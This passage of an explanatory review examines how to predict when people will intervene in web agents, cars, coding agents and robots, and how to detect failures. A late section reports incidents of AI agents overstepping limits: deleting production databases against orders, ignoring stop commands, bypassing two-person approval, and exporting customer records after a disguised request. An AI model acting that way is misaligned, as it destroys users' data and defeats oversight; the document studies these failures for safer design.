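The trained Gemma model has the same accuracy as the program that never predicts an intervention, because its eight correct predictions and eight false alarms cancel out. The two differ in usefulness, though, because when Gemma predicted an intervention, it was right half the time, over three times the base rate. But 16 predictions are too few to estimate precisely how often it is right, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

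Guo and colleagues report that training raised the models' step accuracy in predicting interventions by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. Before training, it predicted an intervention at almost nine in ten steps, so it could have gained all 61.4 points just by learning to predict no intervention at every step.

The larger gain, for LLaVA, probably has more to do with how its answers were scored. The untrained model had an accuracy of 18.3% and caught none of the 37 interventions. Its published precision implies that it answered "no intervention" at only eight of those steps. At the other 29 it must have given neither answer, perhaps because it produced text that the scoring program couldn't parse.

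The earlier CowCorpus model card reports 85.7% accuracy for the same untrained model, apparently on a slightly different test set. The model also caught no interventions there, so 85.7% is the accuracy one would expect if unreadable answers were counted as "no intervention". According to the model card, training raised LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 86.1%. Recall is a better measure of what it learned, and that rose from zero to 20%.

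Accuracy can also give the wrong impression of what information a model needs. When Guo and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet both the screenshot and the text description, its accuracy was higher than with the text alone (74.9% compared with 69.7%), but its F1 score was lower (0.160 compared with 0.208).

In another test, a record of the person's earlier actions raised Claude's accuracy from 76.3% to 81.4%. But the F1 scores published with those results are exactly what they would be if Claude had caught no interventions in either case. The record seems to have reduced false alarms without helping Claude recognize when someone would step in.

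Guo and colleagues put each session entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they did not separate the sets by person. The model was probably trained on other sessions by the people it was tested on, so the results don't show how well it would predict interventions by someone new.

### The Perfect Timing Score

Ordinary precision and recall count a prediction as a false alarm whether it comes one step early, when it may be useful, or ten steps early, when it only interrupts. Guo and colleagues therefore devised the *Perfect Timing Score*, which rewards a prediction at the step where the person intervenes and penalizes predictions at other times. A parameter, α, sets the size of the penalties.

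If a user takes over at step 10 and the model predicts that intervention but also raises a false alarm at step 8, its score is about 0.75.

However, a model that never predicts an intervention would score about 0.68 under the published formula, almost as much as the model in the example. The results table lists such a model at 0, which is more sensible, so the published scores seem to come from a different calculation.

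The trained Gemma model has a timing score of 0.303, and Claude 4 Sonnet has 0.293. This margin is tiny compared with how much the score changes for other reasons, although Guo and colleagues treat it as evidence that training on human sessions helps. When they prompted Claude to reason before answering, it correctly predicted 10 interventions instead of 12 and raised 49 false alarms instead of 55, but its timing score fell from 0.293 to 0.164. On the earlier model card, Claude's timing score was 0.302, practically the same as Gemma's.

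Gemma doesn't have the highest F1 score either. With two worked examples and reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 21 interventions and raised 74 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.318. It caught 13 more interventions than Gemma but raised 66 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only for a user who thinks catching one more intervention is worth more than five extra false alarms.

The commercial models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are far more capable. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that today's models need special training to predict interventions.

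To adapt the predictions to people's styles, Guo and colleagues trained LLaVA further, separately for each group that intervened. The model trained on a group was usually the best at predicting that group, but the model trained on hands-on users predicted takeover users better than the takeover users' own model did. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because takeover users provided only 11 interventions to learn from, compared with 37 from hands-on users. That is plausible, but with so few examples the ranking could also be due to chance.

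If the explanation is right, it makes personalization harder. The agent has little data on someone who seldom intervenes and none on a new user, so it may have to rely on data from people who behave differently.

### PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues built their predictor into the web agent to make PlowPilot. Unlike CowPilot, which lets the user check and interrupt every step, PlowPilot asks for intervention only when its model predicts that the user is likely to step in. Sixteen people, four of whom had taken part in the original sessions, tested PlowPilot and rated its usefulness 36.8% higher than CowPilot's.

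An earlier version of the paper covers only the four returning participants, whose ratings were 26.5% higher. It concludes that because the underlying agent was the same, the gains "arise solely from proactively modeling human intervention". That conclusion is too strong, because the participants used PlowPilot after CowPilot and so had more practice, and people who volunteer for a second round may like web agents more than those who don't.

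The figures for one question also suggest that the comparison was partly between different people. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for whether the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25. Four whole-number ratings can't average 4.05, so the first figure seems to be the average of all 20 original participants, and the second that of the four who came back.

Even if the same people had rated both agents, the ratings would not have shown whether using a trained model to time the interruptions helped, because PlowPilot also interrupted less often. Users may have liked it simply because they no longer had to watch every step. Comparing it with a version that asked for intervention equally often but at random times would have separated the two effects.

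This alternative is quite likely because CowPilot required so much waiting. On the set tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24, but the person had to watch throughout. The trained Gemma model also missed nearly four in five interventions in the offline test. If PlowPilot's predictor also rarely flagged a need for intervention, much of its appeal may have come from leaving people alone.

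*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes an experiment for estimating the effect of intervening in a given situation. At each point where an intervention is possible, the software records the history and the agent's proposed action, then decides at random whether to intervene before the agent continues. Researchers can also use the results to compare a rule for when to intervene with never intervening.

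A study of PlowPilot could randomly show or withhold prompts, both at steps the model had flagged and at steps it had not. If prompts helped much more at the flagged steps, that would suggest the model was identifying where prompts are useful. The researchers would need to measure an outcome for each step, such as whether it led to an error, because a rating at the end covers the whole session. Satisfaction ratings also miss errors that the user never notices, and those may become more common when people have less reason to watch the agent.

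### What people do after taking control

CowCorpus is mainly about when a person steps in. A system that can also predict what the person will do next may be able to take that action first. Wolter and Gomaa (2025), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Autonomous Systems*, tested this with a simulated industrial vacuum cleaner that hands control to a person when it develops a fault.

Wolter and Gomaa gave 30 non-experts 20 faults each to fix, such as "robot driving slow" or dirt remaining behind the machine. The vacuum cleaner had 20 sensors and 26 possible actions. Participants had to click on a sensor to see its reading, so the software recorded each sequence of checks and actions. Wolter and Gomaa removed 24 sequences of unusual length and six that didn't fix the fault. They used 80% of the remaining 570 to train a neural network to predict the next step in a sequence.

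Wolter and Gomaa then had the network handle each fault by itself, choosing one step after another until it took an action. That action solved the problem for five of the 20 faults (25%), compared with about 3% for random choices.

The network was trained on the same faults it was tested on, with an average of about 23 examples of people successfully fixing each one. The test therefore measured how well the network could reproduce known repairs and did not measure how it would handle new faults. However, some faults may have needed several actions, and a test that ends after the first action would count those as failures.

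A 25% success rate could still be useful, because a vacuum cleaner that always tried its own repair before calling someone would avoid a quarter of the calls. This would be worthwhile if an attempt caused less than a quarter as much trouble as a call and a wrong action did no damage. Wolter and Gomaa didn't test this in operation, so their claim that the method can reduce unnecessary handovers is a projection from the simulation.

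They also measured how well the network predicted people's next steps, but they counted a prediction as correct if the person took that step at any point in the sequence. If the network predicted that someone would check the battery next, and they checked it ten steps later, the prediction still counted. This lenient standard is reasonable for a tool that suggests useful checks, but it is a poor measure of whether the network can predict what a person will do next.

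Even by this standard, accuracy dropped sharply when the network predicted more than four steps ahead. It was also lower when the network had seen more of the person's sequence. Wolter and Gomaa attribute this to the participants' detours, which gave the network irrelevant information.

Participants took about 6.5 sensor readings for every action, compared with 13 in the reference solutions, although the paper describes them as reading more sensors than necessary. They seem to have relied more on trial and error. A network that learns from them may do the same, which is harmless in a simulation but could be expensive with a real machine.

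### Coding agents and robots

Later evidence suggests that what people object to depends on the kind of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Other reasons were that the agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third mentioned a risky command or a file that the agent should not touch.

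A predictor that detected only dangerous commands would therefore miss most of the reasons developers give. The survey relies on what people remember and choose to report, so its percentages may not match how often each reason occurs.

The survey also suggests that asking new users a few questions could give the agent a rough profile of them before it has seen any interventions. Among developers who reported stepping in over unrequested changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, a higher share than among other developers.

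Another approach is to predict when an intervention would be useful, without modeling people's habits. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) does this with a monitor for coding agents that learns from hindsight about past runs. Such a monitor doesn't need data on how hands-on each user is, but without data on individual users, it can't learn that one of them dislikes a solution that works.

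When people supervise robots, their patience may be easier to predict than their judgment of a single action. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares three predictors on records of human interventions that were not used to build them. One raised alarms at random, as often as people intervened, and its precision and recall were both 8.4%. Another predicted an intervention whenever the robot's action looked worse than the best available one. It caught 45% of interventions, but its precision was only 11%.

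The third predictor, which tracked whether the robot had recently made progress, had the best precision and recall. People seem to tolerate imperfect actions while the task is progressing and step in when it stalls. If this holds more widely, a system might learn a useful amount about a new supervisor just by measuring how long they let a robot go without progress before taking over.

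## When a person will step in and when it is too late

A supervisor who always waits 30 seconds before taking over from a robot in trouble is easy to predict. That wait is harmless if the robot is stuck at a door, but too long if it is ten seconds from falling down a flight of stairs. A system therefore needs to predict when a person is likely to act, and also estimate when they should act and the last moment at which acting would still help.

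Suppose a car is driving itself toward a stopped truck and will hit it in seven seconds unless it brakes. It can stop in time only if braking starts within four seconds. The driver should brake earlier, perhaps after two seconds, when it becomes clear that the car isn't slowing down. A driver who is watching the road probably will, but one who is reading a message may look up after five seconds, brake as hard as possible and still hit the truck.

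### The chance of acting in the next moment

One way to model when someone will act is to divide time into short intervals and estimate a hazard for each. The *hazard* is the chance that the person intervenes in the next interval, given that they haven't intervened so far. If $T$ is the interval in which they intervene, the hazard in interval $k$ is

$$h_k = P(T = k \mid T \ge k).$$

The chance that they intervene at some point in the first $n$ intervals is

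$$1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

For example, if the hazard is 2% per quarter-second, the chance of an intervention within three seconds, or 12 intervals, is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, about 21.5%. Multiplying 2% by 12 would give 24%, which is too high because the 2% applies only if the person hasn't already intervened.

The hazard usually changes as a situation develops. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of intervening in each quarter-second for two seconds, then a 10% chance in each quarter-second for one more second as the truck gets close. The chance of an intervention within the three seconds is about 39%. But if the driver must intervene within the first two seconds to prevent a crash, the chance of an intervention in time is only about 8%.

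### Lead time and response time

The *lead time* of a warning is the time between the warning and the last useful moment. If the car in the example warns its driver after one second, the lead time is three seconds. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take control will start braking just in time, but one who needs five seconds will start two seconds too late, even though the warning was correct.

If $R$ is the driver's response time and $L$ is the lead time, the warning can help only when $R \le L$. A detector that collects two more seconds of data before warning may therefore be more accurate but prevent fewer collisions.

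Response times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. It cites a large analysis in which studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a lead time based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

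Very early warnings have a different problem. A driver who sees no danger may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the same researchers propose adapting the warning time to the driver. The *time budget*, the time between the request and the expected collision, would equal the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the maneuver. In a simulator experiment with 57 people, buffers of about five to six seconds were best for safety and comfort. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over would therefore get a budget of roughly eight seconds. Many experiments use seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten.

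The experiment is weak evidence for that particular buffer, because every request came seven seconds before the collision. The drivers with the most time left were those who had reacted fastest, and they may have done better because they were more alert.

### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Drivers also take over without a request when they dislike what the car is doing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models during everyday driving. The cars' assistance systems controlled speed and steering, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road.

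About 60% of these takeovers happened during a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. A model trained on all of them would mostly learn to predict drivers' routes, so Wang and Zhou focused on takeovers that happened while the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

Their hazard model covers episodes in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. It measures how quickly the vehicle ahead appears to grow using *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car 40 meters behind another and closing at 4 meters per second has a looming of 0.10 per second.

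To judge whether the looming is more than a driver would accept, Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over. They then started the model from the car's actual position and speed one second earlier and calculated the looming that would have resulted if a person had been driving. *Excess looming* is the actual looming minus this figure. If the actual looming is 0.10 per second and human braking would have reduced it to 0.09, the excess is 0.01 per second.

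The hazard model estimates the chance that the assistance system will disengage in the next quarter-second. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \text{baseline} + 18.5\,D,$$

where $D$ is the excess looming. The baseline depends on the closing speed, the looming and how fast it is changing, the time since the car began closing in, and other factors such as the car's own speed. An increase of 0.01 in $D$ multiplies the odds of disengagement by $e^{0.185}$, or about 1.20.

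A 20% rise in the odds raises the hazard modestly. A hazard of 2% would become 2.4%, and if that increase lasted three seconds, the chance of disengagement over that time would rise from 21.5% to about 25%. An excess of 0.01 is also fairly large for these data, where the median was 0.0036.

The main analysis included 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended in disengagement within three seconds. Wang and Zhou tested the model only on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it, which is a stricter test than the one Guo and colleagues used for web agents. Adding excess looming raised the model's AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random interval with a disengagement above a random interval without one, so guessing gives 0.5. A more flexible model that used the car's recent motion did about as well without excess looming. Excess looming is therefore mainly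 useful as a possible explanation, which is that drivers tend to take over when the car is braking less than a person would.

The researchers also tested the model as an alarm, with three different thresholds:

| False alarms in episodes without a takeover | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 second early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

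Even with the most sensitive threshold, the alarm gave at least one second's notice of fewer than four in ten disengagements. The median notice was between 1 and 1.25 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the review. A distracted driver would need more notice than that, although the car might use the time to prepare its brakes. The episodes lasted at most three seconds, so the test could not measure longer notice than that. Wang and Zhou also selected the episodes with and without takeovers separately, so the results don't show how many false alarms a driver would hear per hour.

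Taking over doesn't end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how long the vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance disengaged. A system that works out the last useful moment has to allow for this delay as well as the driver's response time.

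### Predicting how well the driver will take over

An earlier system, *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021), used neural networks to predict the driver's response before the car asked for help. The researchers trained the networks on data from the ten seconds before each takeover situation, including the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, the car's motion, and what the driver was doing instead of driving. The networks predicted whether the driver would take over (96% accuracy), how long it would take (93%) and how well the driver would steer around an obstacle (83%).

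These figures come from 17 people aged 18 to 30 who sat at a 30-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel. The roughly two million reported observations are mostly repeated sensor readings from the same moments. Each person faced 45 takeover situations, so there were only 765 separate cases.

The time prediction is also imprecise, because its 93% accuracy is for sorting drivers into only three groups: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and over 6.1 seconds. If a car has a lead time of four seconds, a driver correctly placed in the middle group may respond in time or too late. With five groups, accuracy fell to 77%.

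*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three cameras to observe the driver's head, hands and posture, and classified readiness to take over with up to 95.8% accuracy in a simulator. The cameras avoid the need to attach sensors to the driver, but the classification still describes the driver's state before the takeover.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts what happens after a driver takes over. Its model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, reacts late and is more or less sensitive to looming, the apparent growth of an object as it gets closer. The model adjusts these traits to match the real driver's last half-second of steering and braking, then simulates the next three seconds to predict whether the car will crash. The researchers recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 people in a full-size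 simulator and tested the model on 200 that ended in collisions.

| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive driver model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without human limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assumes constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The advantage at two seconds is large. This kind of prediction is useful because the car can correct a poor maneuver while the driver is still making it. But all 200 episodes ended in collisions, so a model that always predicted a crash would have done very well. The comparison doesn't show how often the adaptive model would interfere with a driver who was handling the situation safely.

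### Three annotators and 56 actions

Researchers can count backward from a collision to find when a person needed to step in. Software agents often have no such event to count from, and people may not agree on when to interrupt them.

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators a 56-action record of a coding agent fixing a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Each annotator followed the same written instructions and marked the actions at which someone should tell the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was confused about.

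They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Modgil measured their agreement on where to intervene and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 to treat labels as even tentatively reliable.

Simple percentages would have made the annotators' agreement look better than it was. The two who agreed most gave the same answer on 86% of actions, mainly because both left most actions unmarked. They marked only three of the same actions. Scoring one against the other, as Modgil would score a computer program, gives an F1 score of 0.43. The other two pairs score 0.26 and 0.

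Modgil compared four kinds of automatic trigger with one annotator's labels: a threshold on a simulated frustration level, combinations of that level with repeated actions, certain phrases in the agent's reasoning, and a language model's judgment. None matched the labels well. The best language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.22 in the main results, although it had to choose both the right action and the right type of intervention.

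The frustration threshold triggered on 39% to 80% of actions across five runs. Modgil first attributed this to agents that never recover from difficulty, but according to a later correction, the software could not register recovery or reduce frustration over time. The correction affects the explanation for the constant alarms but not the disagreement between the annotators, who didn't use the software.

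One run and three annotators are too few to show how much people disagree in general. Agreement may also have been unusually hard on this run, because the agent struggled for a while but eventually fixed the bug without anyone needing to interrupt it.

Agreement can be much higher on whether a run needs intervention. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator and a rule-based program judged 60 agent runs. Their agreement was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also chose the same type of intervention in 28 of the 30 runs where both would have stepped in. But the test didn't require them to choose the same moment to intervene.

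### A moment or a window

There may be no single correct moment to warn a person. Suppose a coding agent starts on a bad approach at action 30 and will release broken software to customers at action 50. If the agent takes five actions in the time a person needs to read a warning and respond, a warning from action 30 to action 45 can prevent the release, but one at action 48 is too late. An earlier warning saves more wasted work, while a later one gives the agent a chance to correct itself, so two sensible people could choose actions 33 and 42.

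The Perfect Timing Score and similar measures compare predictions with the one step at which a particular user intervened, so they can't show whether a warning came in time. If the user intervened at action 45, warnings at actions 42 and 48 are equally far from the target, but only the earlier one is useful.

Modgil suggests treating the right time to intervene as a distribution, based on the judgments of many annotators. This would preserve legitimate disagreement, but the deadline for intervening should remain separate from that distribution. Even if most people in a group would intervene at action 48, that could still be too late.

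A window does not explain all the disagreement in the experiment. The annotators and automatic triggers tended to agree on a late stretch of the run, roughly actions 29 to 50. But one pair of annotators agreed only on actions 0, 2 and 18, and another pair agreed on none.

How long people prefer to wait also depends on what waiting achieves. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models monitored a student's reasoning and could step in to help. People intervened less often than the models and later, on average about three-quarters of the way through, compared with one-quarter for the models. Waiting gives a student time to find the mistake, which is often the purpose of the exercise. If an agent is about to delete files, waiting would let it delete them before anyone stepped in.

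Agents can also use up the available time quickly. Modgil's follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), reports a median of 1.53 seconds between an agent's actions. A user who takes 30 seconds to respond to a notification would reply about 20 actions later, unless the agent stops to wait. In the example above, that user would need the warning as soon as the agent started on the bad approach.

### When the window closes before anyone can act

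Among the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 60 involved a visible failure that nobody had a real chance to stop before it took effect. The agent was highly autonomous in 54 of these. Such failures made up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents in the collection and about 1% of the others. The incidents come from public reports, so these percentages are not estimates of how often such failures happen. But the pattern is plausible, because a more autonomous agent does more between opportunities for a person to check its work.

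In one case, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS. Its access token was meant for managing web domains but also allowed destructive changes to live systems. In about nine seconds, the agent used the token to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

The deletion took nine seconds, close to the ten that Mercedes-Benz gives a driver to take over. But the driver hears an alarm and already knows how to brake. A developer watching the agent would have had to notice the command, understand what the token allowed and find a way to stop the deletion. Some of the data might have been lost long before the nine seconds were up.

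Someone who has noticed a problem can still spend much of the response time finding a control that works. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. The agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process there. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In another case, a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The system recorded the export only after the data had left.

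Predicting more accurately when people will intervene would not have solved these problems. If an action takes nine seconds and a person needs 30 to respond, a perfect warning at the start of the action still comes 21 seconds too late. If an action is fast and irreversible, the agent has to wait for the result of a check before starting it.

Designers can avoid some of these checks by making the action reversible. If a hosting company kept deleted databases for a week, for example, the owner would have a week to notice a mistaken deletion. But designers have to build this in before the agent acts, and it can't help with every action. A company can't recall customer records once someone else has copied them.

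When a check is necessary, instructing the agent is not enough. An agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an explicit order not to change anything. A separate approval system is safer, but only if the agent can't inherit a person's right to bypass it. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed the usual two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

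The person giving approval also has to pay attention, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. If the system asked for approval only before actions that are both hard to reverse and too fast to interrupt, reviewers would see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

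## Signs of trouble inside the agent and requests for help

If a system asks for approval only before its riskiest actions, it has to recognize those actions itself. It can detect some signs of trouble from its own state, without a model of the supervisor. For example, the delivery robot's software may assign almost equal probabilities to pushing and pulling a door, which suggests that it hasn't determined which way the door opens.

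Language models and many robot controllers produce output in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. An uncertainty measure summarizes these probabilities. *Entropy*, for example, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens have similar shares. A *probe* instead uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A classifier of imminent failure can use either the probabilities or the activations, but it learns from records of when each run went wrong.

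| Method | What it measures | Where the labels come from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | How evenly the agent spreads probability over its possible outputs | It needs none, except to set a threshold | Errors made with high confidence |
| Probe of activations | Internal patterns that accompany failed runs | The outcome of each run | Failures unlike those in the training data |
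| Classifier of imminent failure | Patterns that come before a failure | A person or another model marks when the run went wrong | Failures with no earlier sign |

A robot's confident error may not show up in its plans, its probabilities or a probe of its internal state. If the robot mistakes a glass wall for an open doorway, it may plan the same path, with the same probabilities, as it would for a real doorway. A probe might still detect something unusual, but only if the probe's training data included similar mistakes that left a trace in the robot's internal state.

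It also matters which part of the agent's output is used to measure uncertainty, because an agent can phrase its reasoning in many ways without being unsure what to do. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent reason about a household task and then name its next action. Another model labeled 2,411 of these steps as correct or incorrect. The entropy of the named action was higher for an incorrect step than for a correct one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the entropy of the reasoning.

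### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company records the highest alarm score from each of 99 successful deliveries. It ranks these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. From then on, the robot stops and asks for help whenever its score rises above the threshold.

If the next successful delivery resembles the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places trigger an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. This method is called *conformal calibration*. With $n$ successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, which here is $0.95 \times 100 = 95$.

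*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the result holds for any number of runs and assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. The alarm score doesn't have to be a true probability, or even a good predictor. But if the robot moves to a building with darker corridors, exchangeability fails and the 5% limit no longer applies.

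The limit is also an average. Some sets of 99 runs produce a threshold that is too low, and about one set in 40 will lead to a false-alarm rate above 10%. The rate can also differ between kinds of delivery. If 90% of successful deliveries involve push doors and have a false-alarm rate of 2%, the other 10% could have a rate of 32% and the average would still be 5%. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), no method can guarantee the target rate for each particular case without further assumptions, unless its answers are too broad to be useful.

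The calculation doesn't limit missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. A program that produced random alarm scores would meet the 5% target for false alarms but catch only 5% of failures. The company could instead calibrate on 99 failed runs and set the threshold just below the fifth-lowest score. That would limit missed failures to about 5%, but it wouldn't limit false alarms. If the scores of failed and successful runs overlap too much, no threshold can meet both targets.

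### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced conformal help requests with KnowNo, a robot planner built around a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option as the answer to a multiple-choice question.

To calibrate the planner, people mark the correct option in 400 example situations. For a target success rate of 85%, the software finds a cutoff that the correct option's probability reaches in at least 85% of the examples, with a small margin for an unlucky sample. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

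For example, suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the cutoff is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks. If the metal bowl has a probability of 0.9, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows confident errors like this one, as long as the total error rate stays below 15%.

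In tests with a robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, slightly above its 85% target. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a simpler rule with the same planning success. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan.

When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the planner still met the target but asked for help 86% of the time. A poor model therefore takes more of the helper's time without breaking the guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly. If the kitchen robot's helper answered one request in ten incorrectly, planning success could drop by up to 7 percentage points.

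### INSIGHT and sequences of readings

KnowNo needs a short list of options, but *vision-language-action models* don't have one because they turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested whether the token probabilities of one such model, π0-FAST, could show when a robot arm needed help.

At each step, π0-FAST generates a short movement as a sequence of tokens. INSIGHT computes four values for each token: its entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and estimates of the uncertainty from ambiguity in the situation and from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network takes the whole sequence of values as input and estimates the chance that the robot needs help at that step.

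Karli and colleagues trained one version on labels for each step. An expert marked a step as needing help if the movement did not contribute to the task. The researchers trained a second version only on whether each run succeeded. For comparison, they applied conformal thresholds to a single uncertainty score per step. The data came from 160 runs of four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as putting corn in a pot.

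| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on labels for each step | 88.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes of whole runs | 76.2% | 85.3% | 18.5% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 48.4% | 32.3% | 81.8% |

The threshold met its target of missing at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help, but its accuracy was very low. Because the signal was weak, meeting the target required so many alarms that two in three were false. The published figures imply that the robot needed help at about 27% of steps, so a program that never asked for help would have been right about 73% of the time. The version trained on outcomes was barely more accurate than that.

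Karli and colleagues conclude that the sequence of readings contains information that a single score loses. This is plausible, but INSIGHT also used four kinds of reading instead of one and learned from labeled examples, while the conformal method used labels only to choose a cutoff. Comparing INSIGHT with a classifier trained on the averages of the same four readings would have better tested whether the sequence matters.

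In failed runs, the version of INSIGHT trained on step labels first asked for help at step 5.6 on average, and the other version at step 7.9. The version trained on step labels also interrupted successful runs more often, with about 0.7 requests per run compared with 0.1. Labeling required someone to judge every step, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

All the methods did worse in another 469 runs with unfamiliar objects or new arrangements. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, and the thresholds produced many false alarms. Adding these runs to the training data did not consistently help.

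### Probes of robot controllers

*SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from a robot controller's activations instead of its token probabilities. In a plot of π0-FAST's activations, those from failing runs fell in the same region even when the tasks were different. The researchers trained a probe on whole runs labeled as successes or failures, then tested it in simulation. The probe ranked a failed run above a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks from the training set and about 78% of the time on new tasks.

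Simple summaries of token uncertainty scored between 48% and 62% in the same tests, where guessing would score 50%. This fits the poor results of the single thresholds in INSIGHT and suggests that a robot controller can fail without its average token probabilities showing it.

*SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those before anything went wrong. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a probe trained on steps after the mistake learns what a failed run looks like rather than what leads to one, so they left those steps out. They used Google's Gemini to mark, from videos of the runs, when each failure became apparent or when a human operator would have taken over. The labels cost about one cent per failed run.

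The researchers measured the share of failures each method detected by the marked time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. The table compares their probe with the version of SAFE that reads activations in sequence and with a simple measure of whether a step's activations are closer to those of failed or successful training runs.

| Test | New probe | SAFE | Closeness to past failures |
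|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 67.8% | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| New tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 30.6% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% | 22.3% |
| A new skill, such as pushing a button | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| New task on a real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

The simple measure was best on familiar tasks but no better than chance with a new skill, so testing on familiar tasks is a poor way for a company to choose a detector. The new probe had its clearest advantage with new skills, but all the methods lost much of their ability to detect failures early. On the real robot, even the best of the three was only slightly better than random alarms.

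Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated their probe to limit both false alarms and missed failures. The procedure looks for a threshold that meets both targets with at least 90% confidence, and reports when it can't find one. Across 14 training runs of the probe in simulation, it found no threshold in four to seven of them, depending on the target. A company could decide against deployment based on such a result.

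When the procedure gave a threshold, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. Earlier conformal methods met the false-alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of cases. Part of that difference may be because the new procedure could skip the hard runs, while the earlier methods had to give a threshold in all 14.

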